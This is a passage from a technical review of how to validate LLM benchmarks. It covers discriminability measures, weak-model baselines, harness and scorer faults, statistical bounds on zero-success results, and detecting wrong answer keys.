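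The same thing happens with real results. Two of the eleven models scored zero on AIME 2024, and recalculating the Discriminability Score without them lowers it from 0.74 to 0.52. The authors acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to the choice of models, particularly on small benchmarks, and give a 95% interval for AIME of 0.54 to 1.19.

A benchmark can also have a high value without being able to rank the best models. AIME's value is 0.74, but first place is still in doubt. The top two scores were 53.3% and 36.7%, a gap of nearly 17 points. Because the benchmark has only 30 problems, the standard error of that gap is about 13 points if the runs are independent.

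The formula has another weakness on benchmarks with high average scores. It divides by the mean, so the result depends on whether the evaluator counts passes or failures. On MATH-500, a set of easier maths problems, the models scored between 49% and 87%, and the published Discriminability Score is 0.16. The same results expressed as error rates give 0.39. The models are equally far apart in both cases, but 0.16 falls in the "minimal" range and 0.39 is almost "good".

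Other measures of spread avoid that problem but still increase sharply when a failing model is added. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) uses the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a model's score and the mean score. For the four invented scores it is 0.012, and adding the small model raises it to 0.19. The highest value for any benchmark in the paper is 0.108.

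Islam and colleagues ran the same twelve models, from leading commercial systems to an open model with 8 billion parameters, on every benchmark they compared. Because no benchmark's spread was widened by a weaker set of models, the comparisons between benchmarks are more meaningful than any single value. Their machine-learning questions separated the models more than the corresponding part of MMLU-Pro did (0.108 against 0.067). Even so, an evaluator who wants to know whether a benchmark can rank strong models should calculate any measure of spread on the strong models alone and report the known-failure baseline separately.

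### Questions that separate no one

Measures of spread use total scores, which don't show how many questions contribute to the differences between models. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, counted them for a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve models he tested answered 143 of the questions correctly, and all twelve failed another 5. These 148 questions, more than a third of the benchmark, did not separate any pair of models.

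Pall's measure counts the pairs that each question separates. If k of the twelve models answer correctly, each of those k differs from each of the 12 − k that don't, so the number of separated pairs is

D(k) = k(12 − k)

This D counts pairs of models, unlike Johnson's index. It is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 36, out of 66 pairs, when six are right and six are wrong. The 134 questions that between four and nine models answered correctly make up a third of the benchmark but account for 68.9% of the total D. On average, a question separates 22.9% of the pairs.

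Adding a known-failure baseline would make these figures look much better without making the original twelve models any easier to tell apart. If a thirteenth model got every question wrong, each of the 143 questions that the other twelve all answered correctly would separate 12 pairs, so the number of questions that separate no pair would drop from 148 to 5. The average share of pairs separated would rise from 22.9% to about 32%.

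Many of them are hard to tell apart. Pall found significant differences in 36 of the 66 pairs at the 5% level. However, the questions came from only 34 documents, and questions about the same document are not independent. When he allowed for this, the number fell to 29, and when he also corrected for the number of comparisons, it fell to 11. The simple standard errors in the 100-task example would be too small for the same reason if several of its tasks came from one codebase or document.

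The smallest model in the study would have made a poor known-failure baseline. When a program compared each answer with a reference text, Gemma 3 4B, which is at about the upper size limit for a very small model, scored 78.8% and came sixth, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 76.1%. When another language model judged the open-ended answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to first with 94.8% and Gemma 3 4B fell to last with 87.2%. So the gap between a weak model and a strong one can reverse when the scorer changes, even though the answers are the same.

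### Does the gap reflect the ability the benchmark claims to measure?

Suppose someone publishes 100 difficult Latin translation tasks as a cybersecurity benchmark. A very small model passes 2 and a strong one passes 60. The benchmark has separated two models that certainly differ in cybersecurity skill, as known-groups validation requires, even though none of its tasks involve cybersecurity.

Any test that draws on general ability will separate models whose abilities are far enough apart, whatever the test is meant to measure. The small model and the strong one differ in size, training data, knowledge, ability to follow instructions and much else. With only two models, any of these differences could explain the gap equally well.

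This problem affects larger comparisons too. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined statistical models used to infer underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores. He found that the inferred capabilities are often proxies for model size, because size predicts performance so strongly. If this can happen with many results, a comparison of one tiny model with one enormous one can't rule it out.

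Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order without measuring the same skill, because strong models tend to do well on everything. *Benchmark²* treats it as a sign of quality if a benchmark's ranking matches those of others in its field. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested whether benchmarks can agree in this way without measuring the same skill. They used 29 models, seven of them with fewer than 1.7 billion parameters, and asked whether machine-translated versions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge originally written in English, could replace tests written in the local language.

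Model rankings on SwedishFacts, a local test about Swedish people and events, correlated significantly with rankings on the translated MMLU. But after the researchers controlled for model size and proficiency in Swedish, MMLU scores added no significant information (p = 0.242). With the same controls, MMLU scores still explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores on a test based on Swedish entrance and licensing exams. The method can therefore distinguish agreement due to general strength from agreement beyond it. The reason for the difference between the two tests is less certain, because SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice answers, and 29 models is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

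The best reply to the objection is to test more models, some of intermediate ability and some of similar ability. Models of intermediate ability show where the gap opens. (A planned series of them is called a model ladder.) On OlympiadBench, the Qwen2.5 models scored 0%, 8.1% and 52.2% at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, so most of the improvement came above 7 billion. The Qwen3 models scored 28.9%, 61.8% and 64.8% at 1.7, 8 and 32 billion. Testing only the smallest and largest model in each family would have shown gaps of 52 and 36 points, but not that the benchmark separates the two larger Qwen3 models by only 3 points.

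Testing intermediate models doesn't fully answer the objection, because general ability usually rises with size too, so scores on the Latin benchmark would probably climb just as steadily. A stricter check is to compare models with similar general ability that differ in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, an evaluator could take two copies of one model and give only one extra training in cybersecurity. The trained copy should score higher on a real cybersecurity benchmark but not on the Latin one. This is still known-groups validation, with groups that differ mainly in the relevant skill.

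Differences between similar models are small, so the evaluator needs many more tasks to detect them. A finding of no difference is also ambiguous. In Pall's study, GPT-OSS 20B scored 76.8% and GPT-OSS 120B scored 77.1%, and the two models got many of the same questions wrong. He concludes that the extra parameters did not fix whatever limits the models on this benchmark. If so, the benchmark measures more than size. But the larger model may be better at regulatory reasoning in ways that these questions are too coarse to detect. To decide between these explanations, an evaluator would need independent evidence of how the two models differ in that skill.

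## When the small model scores zero, did it fail the task?

Suppose a 0.6-billion-parameter model scores zero on 50 coding tasks, as the evaluator predicted. The zero has three possible explanations. A fault in the set-up may have prevented the model from making a proper attempt, or the scorer from reading it. The model may have made a proper attempt and failed with this particular harness, prompt and number of tries. Or it may be unable to do the tasks under any conditions.

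An evaluator checking a benchmark only needs to show that the model had a proper attempt and failed, and rarely needs the much stronger claim that it can't do the tasks at all. A faulty run is the more immediate danger, because it can produce the same zero the evaluator predicted.

### Faults that look like failure

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. A chat template is the code that adds these markers to a prompt. If the harness omits the template or uses another model's, the model may continue the prompt instead of answering it. This is an easy mistake to make. Cao, Gang and Veluri found in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) that the software for FLARE, a set of financial benchmarks, sends prompts without a template by default, even to chat models.

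A tool call can fail because the model made a mistake or because the harness rejected a valid call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) lists mistakes that small models typically make, such as leaving out a required argument, pluralising a tool's name or writing a date the way a person would. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a harness they built for small models. At one stage it blocked any Python script containing the word "format", because a safety filter treated the word as a command to erase a disk. After they fixed this filter and a related one, the average score on the two affected tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50.

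Context overflow is harder to spot. An agent's transcript grows with each tool call, and once it exceeds the model's context window, the harness has to drop text. If it drops the oldest first, the model loses the task instructions. Harnesses also shorten tool output to save space. Wang and Huang tested a setting that kept only the last 2,500 characters of output, on a task where three error messages appeared earlier in a log. A two-billion-parameter model averaged 1.00 with the setting off. With it on, the model averaged 0.35 because it invented three plausible messages. In a results table, this would look like ordinary hallucination.

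The harness may also cut off the model's output before it reaches an answer, or the parser may miss an answer the model gave. On FLARE's news-headline questions, the scorer accepts "Yes" only if the output contains nothing else. One model wrote "Yes", a few blank lines and "Yes" again, and the scorer recorded "No". Cao and colleagues found that nine of the 34 published scores for this task match, to four decimal places, the score of a model that never produces an exact "Yes".

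A strong model's pass in the same harness doesn't rule out such faults, because strong models can work around defects that stop weak ones. In *We Debug Our AI Harness on Weak Models on Purpose*, Kravchenko (2026) explains that his company, Archestra, runs its chat product on cheap models every night for this reason. Their failures revealed, for example, that the product had no program for opening zip files, although some tasks came as zip files. A strong model could probably have written a few lines of code to unpack them. The account comes from the vendor and gives no scores from before the repairs, so it doesn't show how much the defects had lowered the weak models' scores.

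Whether a failure counts as a fault depends partly on what the benchmark measures. In its elicitation guidelines, ARC Evals (now METR) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which a bug fix or a little training would remove on almost any task, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. It classes a failure to follow simple formatting as spurious. That makes sense for a chemistry benchmark that happens to require tool calls, but less sense for a benchmark of tool use, which tests the ability to call tools correctly. The group describes these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested.

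### Recording how a run ended

A model can score zero because its answer was wrong or because it produced no answer that someone could judge. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, propose recording the two separately. Before judging whether an output is correct, they make a fixed record of why the model stopped, whether it gave a final answer, whether the parser could read that answer, and how long the output was. A second record covers the judgement, including which scorer they used and which outputs it checked.

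They tried the scheme on three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, all much stronger than a known-failure baseline. Each model answered 150 maths problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The counts below follow from their published figures.

| What happened | Qwen (450 outputs) | DeepSeek (300 outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the limit without a final answer | 49 | 5 |
| Hit the limit after giving an answer | 1 | 0 |
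| Stopped normally without a readable answer | 3 | 2 |
| Stopped normally, marked wrong | 24 | 68 |
| Stopped normally, marked correct | 373 | 225 |

Qwen had 77 outputs that earned no credit, and DeepSeek had 75. But 49 of Qwen's were cut off at the length limit, while nearly all of DeepSeek's were complete answers that the scorer rejected. All of these outputs would be counted as wrong in an accuracy figure.

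When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished outputs reached an answer, and the scorer marked three correct. A longer limit doesn't always turn a zero into a pass, but without trying one, the evaluator can't tell which zeros would change.

The automatic scorer had also wrongly rejected many of the complete answers. Yang and Hou showed 164 rejected answers to a panel of three language models, which unanimously judged 118 of them correct. Counting these would move DeepSeek from 7.9 points behind Qwen to 6.9 points ahead. The panel checked a larger share of DeepSeek's rejected answers than of Qwen's, so the reversal doesn't cleanly measure the scorer's error. The three panel models may also make the same mistakes. Even so, a scorer that rejects this many correct answers could easily give a small model a zero when it had solved a few tasks.

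The same records are useful for agents, along with how many tool calls the model made, how many the harness accepted and how long the run lasted. The "reason for stopping" field also needs checking, because in Wang and Huang's experiments one harness recorded eight lost connections to the model as completed runs.

### One set of outputs, scored 0 and 0.66

An unreadable output can score zero, though it doesn't always. In one FLARE task, a model classifies 200 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Cao and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on it, and none of the 200 outputs contained either answer. The model scored 0 because FLARE's general scoring rule for classification gives no credit when no answer is found.

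FLARE's own rule for this task gave the same 200 outputs a score of 0.66. The rule looks for synonyms of the permitted answers and fills in "good" if it finds none. It found a synonym in one output and filled in "good" for the other 199. Since 66% of the applicants are good risks, a program that always answers "good" would get the same score. The software has a field for missing answers, but it is always empty on this task because the rule supplies an answer for every output.

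Another widely used evaluation program would have given the model a score of 0.655, for a different reason. The applicants' data contain codes such as "A11", and in 199 of the 200 outputs the program counted the "A" in these codes as a choice of option A.

This is worse than an ordinary scoring error for a known-failure baseline, because the score can match the evaluator's prediction even though the model did not answer any questions. An evaluator who expected a floor of zero would accept the 0, and one who knew that a constant answer gets 66% would accept the 0.66.

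A simple remedy is to report coverage, the share of outputs that contain a readable answer. If the scorer marks unreadable outputs wrong, then

accuracy = coverage × accuracy on readable outputs

and a score of zero can come from either factor. On the same loan task, a Qwen model scored 1.5%, which looks like near-total failure. Its coverage was 2%, and it was right on three of the four applicants for whom it gave a readable answer. Four answers are too few to show any ability, but they also can't show that the model lacks it.

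Full coverage is not enough either, because the parser may extract something other than the model's answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had 100% coverage and scored 0.66. But in all 200 cases, the parser had matched a passage where the model repeated the question, "good or bad", and had picked whichever option came first in the parser's list. Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that answered every question in its own words, scored only 0.345.

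Cao and colleagues obtained these results without a chat template and with a limit of 128 tokens, so the models might have produced more readable answers under better conditions. They checked whether the limit was the cause and found that only about 9% of the unreadable outputs across four tasks ended in the middle of a marked reasoning passage. However, that count would miss any unmarked explanation that was cut off at 128 tokens before it reached a conclusion.

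### Easy tasks that the small model should pass

Reading every failed run would expose most of these faults, but it takes a long time. A quicker check is to add a few very easy tasks that the small model should pass. If it fails those too, the evaluator should suspect the pipeline before the model. In its guidelines, ARC Evals similarly treats low success on easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation.

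The easy tasks must go through the same template, tools, parser and scorer as the real ones. For Couch's refactoring task, they might be to report the first line of a named file, replace one word in it, or run the unit tests and say how many passed. Each tests one step of the real task, so a failure also helps locate the fault. At least one easy task should include as much text as the real tasks accumulate, since a short one can't reveal a context overflow. Another should need an output about as long as a real solution.

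Five such tasks are enough to catch a fault that affects every run. If the small model has a 90% chance of passing each one when everything works, and the results are independent, the chance that it fails three or more is below 1%. An evaluator could therefore require at least three passes before accepting a score of zero on the real tasks.

On AgentFloor, Qwen3 0.6B passed most of the easiest tasks, so the harness could evidently deliver a prompt to it and read its answers. FunctionGemma passed none of them. It may be too weak, but its scores alone don't show that the harness ran it properly.

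Easy tasks can't reveal faults specific to a hard task, such as a missing file or a wrong answer key. Finding those still requires a reference solution.

### The same model in a different harness

Once the evaluator has ruled out a fault, a zero means that the model failed under the test conditions. For very small models, those conditions can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and Huang ran Gemma 4 E2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on 18 tasks such as fixing a bug, cleaning a dataset and planning a software release. They used four harnesses on one machine, with the same time limits and scorer, which awards partial credit for the files the model leaves behind. They then repeated the comparison with a second small model, and again with a new set of 18 tasks.

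| Harness | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.779 | 0.845 |
| goose | 0.271 | 0.096 | 0.327 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.254 |
| opencode | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.029 |

Gemma scored 0.821 in Mingbird, 0.271 in goose (the strongest of the three rivals), and 0.017 in opencode. An evaluator would probably have accepted the opencode score as the predicted failure.

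Wang and Huang built Mingbird and wrote both sets of tasks and the scorer, so they may have unintentionally favoured the kinds of task that Mingbird handles well. The rival harnesses were designed mainly for large models or other operating systems, and most of the results come from a single run per task. On a subset of nine tasks, a later version of Mingbird scored 0.788, down from 0.914 for the version in the table. However, Wang and Huang fixed the 18 original tasks before the comparison and published the result of every run. Mingbird also came first or joint first in all three domains of τ²-bench, which they did not write. Even if their choices account for half of the gap between Mingbird and goose, the harness would still account for about 27 points.

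The gap was much smaller for a stronger model. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.876 in Mingbird and 0.801 in goose, a difference that could be due to chance. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason. But if the pattern holds, the harness affects scores most for the models evaluators would choose as known-failure baselines.

Wang and Huang conclude that the small model barely attempted the tasks in the rival harnesses, so most of its failures there were not wrong answers. Of its 54 runs, 31 scored zero, and 53 ended within two minutes although the model had at least 90 minutes. It is not always clear whether the set-up or the model was at fault. Wang and Huang suspect that opencode sometimes treats a failure to get started as a finished task, which would be a fault in the set-up, but they did not inspect its code. The evidence of a set-up fault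 is stronger for agent-mini, where a 35-billion-parameter model scored zero on 14 of 18 tasks and half its runs lasted less than 27 seconds. The same model averaged 0.941 in Mingbird.

Part of Mingbird's advantage comes from checking the model's work. When the model tries to end the task, the harness inspects the files and makes it continue if something is missing or a test fails. Switching off most of these checks lowered Gemma's average from 0.861 to 0.710, which is still far above its score in any rival harness. Asking the model in the prompt to check its own work did not help. In goose, its score fell from 0.327 to 0.281.

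A harness with such checks arguably does some of the task itself. It doesn't supply any solutions, but it keeps the small model working on the problem, which stronger models do without help. The plain harness is the fairer test if the benchmark is meant to measure that persistence. But if the benchmark is meant to measure coding, a zero in the plain harness is weak evidence that the small model can't code.

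Gumaan identifies another way an ordinary harness can hold a small model back. When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the transcript and ask the model to continue. In six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model more likely to repeat the failed call. When the models had four possible actions, the probability that they would choose the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the call being in the transcript, whatever the error message said. Replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

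A small model that repeats itself less won't necessarily complete more tasks, because it may just make a different mistake. Gumaan also tried deleting failed calls altogether, which made exact repeats 2.6 times as common but didn't change the success rate.

### What zero successes rule out

To claim that a model can't do a task, an evaluator needs more than one attempt. Suppose that the model has the same probability p of passing on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is

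(1 − p)ⁿ

A high pass rate makes a long run of failures unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the pass rate at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 attempts, the bound is about 9.5%, and for 100 attempts it is about 3%. When the number of attempts is large, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. Couch gave each model ten attempts, so the three local models that never succeeded could still have had a pass rate of up to 26%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts, and no number of attempts brings it to zero.

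In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave Qwen3.5 9B, which is larger than a very small model, 32 attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On one task it failed every time, so the upper bound on its pass rate is 8.9%. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, passed 26 of its 32 attempts at that task in the same harness, which shows that the task was possible and that the scorer could recognise a solution. On another task, Qwen3.5 9B succeeded once in 32 attempts. If that reflects its true pass rate, an evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would see only failures 73% of the time.

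The bound applies to a task the evaluator chose in advance, and is less reliable for a task picked because the model never passed it. Qwen3.5 9B never passed 39 of the 89 tasks, and some of those zeros are probably bad luck. A model with a true pass rate of 5% on a task would fail all 32 attempts about one time in five.

Asking the model whether it can do a task is no substitute for testing it. Qwen3.5 9B estimated its chance of success at 88% before starting the task that it failed 32 times.

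### One task or a hundred

The formula gives an upper bound of 3% whether the 100 failures come from 100 attempts at one task or one attempt at each of 100 tasks. The bound applies only to that task's pass rate in the first case, and to the average pass rate across all 100 tasks in the second. The bound on the average still holds if some tasks are easier than others, because for a given average, 100 failures in a row are most likely when every task has the same pass rate.

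| Design, with no successes | Bound on the average pass rate | Bound on any single task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts at 1 task | 3% (that task only) | 3% |
| 5 attempts at each of 20 tasks | 3% | 45% |
| 1 attempt at each of 100 tasks | 3% | 95% |

With one attempt per task, a model could therefore have considerable ability that the test didn't detect. A model that passes one of the 100 tasks 90% of the time and never passes the others would still score zero on one run of the benchmark in ten. If it instead passed three of the tasks half the time each, it would score zero on one run in eight.

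Evaluators should spread the attempts over many tasks to find out whether the benchmark as a whole is beyond the small model. If they want to say that the model can't do a particular task, perhaps because that task is dangerous, they should concentrate the attempts on it.

Both bounds hold only if the attempts are independent. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, so 100 runs from the same starting point will usually be near-copies and provide little more evidence than one. Evaluators who repeat a task therefore need some randomness in the output. Retries within a single run aren't independent either, since the model can see its earlier failures and, as Gumaan found, tends to repeat them. If the harness is broken, all 100 attempts will fail for the same reason, and the bound will describe the pass rate with that broken harness, however good the model is.

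### What thousands of attempts can find

The best-known experiment on repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. It gave them up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems they solved at least once. On a set of programming-contest problems, Gemma 2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On a single pass through 100 such problems, it would score zero about 98% of the time, even though it could solve some of them with more attempts.

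The share of 128 maths problems that Pythia 160M answered correctly at least once rose from 0.27% with one attempt per problem to 57% with 10,000. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, because Brown and colleagues compared only the final answer with the answer key, and many maths problems have a short number as their answer. A model that guesses the right number once in 5,000 attempts on average, without any sound reasoning, has an 86% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it valid, but those answers came from Llama 3 8B, a far more capable model, on easier problems.

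*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem using a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers between them. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts. The paper proposes counting only the questions that a model answers correctly in some minimum share of its attempts, such as 20%. On a harder version of the questions, requiring success in just 2.5% of attempts sharply lowered the model's result. Multiple-choice questions are even more vulnerable, since a guesser with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026), a study of a method for training reasoning models, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its repeated-sampling results.

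None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved a single programming-contest problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. The upper bound on the pass rate for each problem is 0.03%, which is strong evidence that the models could not solve them. But for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. In the same study, Llama 3 70B solved all but one of the sampled grade-school maths problems at least once. It failed all 10,000 attempts at the remaining problem, whose answer key was wrong.

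Command-line tasks are more convincing than short numerical answers, because a model is unlikely to configure a server correctly by chance. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B solved 42% of 100 such tasks on one attempt and 85% at least once in 32 attempts. On their harder set of 89 tasks, its success rate rose from 21.6% to 56.2%.

These higher figures rely on the benchmark's scorer to find the successful attempt. When Qwen3.5 9B chose the best of its own 32 attempts on the easier benchmark, its choice passed only 54% of the time. The model can produce a solution to most of the tasks, but a user without an answer key would often not end up with a correct solution.

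Extra training also changes what a small model can do. Suvarna and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 9B with Tmax-9B, a version that other researchers had trained further on command-line tasks. On the easier benchmark, the training raised the share of tasks passed on one attempt from 42% to 55%, but with 32 attempts the two models were practically equal, at 85% and 84%. The training seems to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B solved 55 tasks with 32 attempts, compared with Qwen's 50, so the training may also have enabled the model to solve a few new tasks.

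A known-failure baseline doesn't need thousands of attempts or special training, because the evaluator is checking the benchmark, not looking for the small model's limits. But the small model should get the same care as the strong one. If an evaluator spends a week adjusting prompts and tools for the strong model and gives the small one the default settings, some of the gap between their scores will come from that extra work.

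## What follows when the small model scores well?

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a 0.6-billion-parameter model will pass at most one of fifty tasks, and it passes twelve. Several explanations are possible, and they imply different results if the evaluator changes one part of the test.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer accepts too much | Read the outputs that passed | They are wrong, empty or unfinished |
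| The model memorised the answers | Rewrite the tasks so that the answers change | The model passes the originals and fails the new versions |
| The format is guessable | Shuffle the options or add more | The score falls towards the new guessing rate |
| The answer key is wrong | Compare with stronger models, then solve the task by hand | The stronger models agree on another answer, which proves right |
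| The tasks are easier than expected | Run small models from other developers | Most of them pass too |
| The model has the ability | Write new tasks of the same kind | The model passes these as well, while other small models fail |

More than one explanation can be true at once. It is best to start by reading the twelve passing outputs, since this needs no new runs. Some scorers give credit for no work, as τ-bench did with the do-nothing agent. If the outputs are sound solutions, the scorer is probably not at fault. On a multiple-choice test, though, the output may be a single letter, and reading it won't help.

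### Memorised answers and guessable formats

To check for memorisation, an evaluator rewrites a task so that the method stays the same but the answer changes. If the original task is to find how far a train travels in 3 hours at 80 km/h, the new version might use 7 hours at 90 km/h. A model that can do the calculation will answer 630, and one that answers 240 is repeating the original solution.

Rewriting only the twelve tasks that the model passed would exaggerate the drop in its score. Suppose the model has memorised nothing and has a 24% chance of passing each of the fifty tasks. It would pass about three of the twelve rewritten ones, and the fall from twelve to three would look like proof of memorisation. The evaluator can avoid this by rewriting all fifty, or by rerunning the twelve originals alongside the new versions. A strong model should also attempt both versions, to check whether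 the rewritten tasks are harder.

With multiple-choice questions, going from four options to ten lowers the guessing rate from 25% to 10%, so a model that was guessing loses more than half its score. Yes-or-no questions leave no room for extra options, but a different measure can help. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, test whether models can recognise grammatical errors in 30 languages. Each language has 50 sentences with an error and 50 without. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50% of them right, so Burkert and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient:

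MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors the model catches and FN the number it misses. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepts and FP the number it wrongly flags. MCC runs from −1 to 1, and by convention a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. If a small model catches 10 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 5 of the 50 correct sentences, its accuracy is 55% and its MCC is 0.14.

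A question can also contain an unintended clue to its answer. In four of the languages, a rule based only on sentence length would match the correct label on 72% to 90% of the items. Burkert and colleagues checked whether models used this shortcut by comparing their accuracy on items where the rule works with their accuracy on items where it fails. Accuracy where the rule works ranged from 9.6 points lower to 5.6 points higher, so they concluded that the models were not relying on length. An evaluator can run the same check on a small model's existing answers for any clue that is easy to measure.

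### Easy tasks and capable small models

If the small model's passes survive these checks, the tasks may be easy or the model may be good. Results from other small models can help show which. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B both scored about 41% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with numerical answers, while Qwen3 0.6B scored 68%.

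Guessing on such questions would score close to zero, so all three models did far better than chance. An evaluator who expected any of them to fail GSM8K would have overestimated the difficulty of the problems. But difficulty doesn't explain why Qwen3 scored 27 points higher than an earlier model of nearly the same size from the same developer. Better training could explain it, and so could more exposure to the test problems or close copies of them. Testing the models on rewritten problems would help to decide between these explanations.

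If the small model scored well because the tasks are easy, the evaluator needs harder ones. If it is the only small model that does well, and it also passes new tasks, the benchmark may be sound and the evaluator needs a weaker baseline. In either case, the report should state that the evaluator wrongly predicted the model would fail.

### When small models pass and large ones fail

A wrong answer key can give a small model credit for a mistake and mark a large model's correct answer wrong. Hu and colleagues looked for questions with this pattern in six benchmarks. They ran six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 20 times on each question, with some randomness in the output, and counted how many of each model's 20 answers matched the key. If stronger models are at least as likely to be right, their counts should not be lower than weaker models' counts by more than chance allows.

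One GSM8K question asks how many reports Vince can staple between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM if he staples 30 every 15 minutes. The answer key gives 360. From the weakest model to the strongest, the number of answers matching the key was 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Qwen3 1.7B matched it in 19 of 20 answers, while the three largest models gave the correct answer, 1800, every time.

The large models correctly answered 1,800, because Vince staples 120 reports an hour for the 15 hours from 8:00 AM to 11:00 PM. The answer key mistakes 11:00 PM for 11:00 AM and counts only three hours, so a small model that made the same mistake got full marks.

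To decide which reversals are too large to blame on chance, Hu and colleagues compare two descriptions of the counts. One gives each model its own success rate: 30%, 95%, 15% and three zeros. The other requires that the rate never falls as the models get stronger. The best fit under that rule is the same rate for all six models, 28 correct answers out of 120, or 23%. The measure of how much worse the restricted description fits is

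D = 2 × (ln L₁ − ln L₂)

where L₁ is the likelihood of the counts under the free description and L₂ is their likelihood under the restricted one. Leaving out a constant that cancels, ln L₁ is −24.6 and ln L₂ is −65.2, so D is about 81. Hu and colleagues then simulated 217 patterns in which the success rate never falls, 200,000 times each. No simulated set of counts had a D as large as this question's. They flag a question for review if, under every pattern, at most about 5% of the simulated values are as large as its own.

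They describe one flagged question from each benchmark, and all six turned out to have a fault.

| Benchmark | Question | Correct out of 20, weakest to strongest | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | How many reports did Vince staple? | 6, 19, 3, 0, 0, 0 | The key counts 3 hours instead of 15 |
| TriviaQA | Which African country produces the most cocoa? | 19, 20, 10, 0, 0, 0 | The key accepts Ghana but not Ivory Coast |
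| GPQA | What volume of hydrogen is left over? | 19, 4, 3, 4, 0, 2 | The correct answer appears as two options |
| MMLU | Which fallacy is this? | 20, 0, 20, 19, 0, 1 | Two options name the same fallacy |
| PopQA | What genre is *My Family*? | 0, 0, 0, 17, 0, 18 | The title belongs to a sitcom and a film |
| MATH | A puzzle about counting divisors | 17, 20, 20, 20, 0, 20 | Software extracted 12 from a solution whose answer is 6 |

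The MATH question shows why someone still has to solve the problem. Five of the six models usually or always gave 12, the wrong answer listed in the key. Only Qwen3 32B answered 6. An evaluator who relied on a vote among the models would have confirmed the faulty key.

### How far to trust the flags

The test depends on the order of the models, and Hu and colleagues ranked them separately for each benchmark, by accuracy on the same questions they wanted to check. On MATH, Qwen3 14B ranks above Qwen3 32B because it scored 88.12% against 88.10%, a difference of one question in 5,000. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, three questions out of 448 separate the two weakest models. Two models that are equally good overall will each do better on some questions, so reversals between them are expected. The simulations also treat the order as certain.

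The share of questions flagged ranged from 8% on MATH to 56% (252 questions) on GPQA. Chance alone should account for at most about 22 of those 252 if the 5% threshold works as intended. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged questions proved defective. The six confirmed faults were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish a rate.

Other results suggest that many flags depend more on the models than on the questions. From the same set of GSM8K questions, the method flagged 9% using the Qwen3 models, 4% using the older Qwen2.5 models and 28% using a mixture of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a flag can result from a model's particular strengths or from the scoring, as well as from a defect in the question.

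The method also misses some faults. If the key to the stapling question had been 377, no model would have matched it, so all six counts would have been zero and there would have been no reversal to detect. The fault was visible only because the wrong key was an answer that a small model tends to give. The method would also miss a scorer that accepts everything, since every model would get 20 out of 20, and a leaked answer that all six models had memorised.

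Using fewer models makes the flags less stable. When Hu and colleagues kept only the weakest model, the strongest and one in between, the decision to flag or not stayed the same for 66% to 76% of GPQA questions, depending on which middle model they kept. The figure for GSM8K was 94% to 95%, but a method that flagged nothing would agree on 91% of those questions. An evaluator with one small model and one strong one has even less evidence. The questions that only the small model passes are useful to read first, but counting them does not give the number of errors.

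### Reversals with a correct answer key

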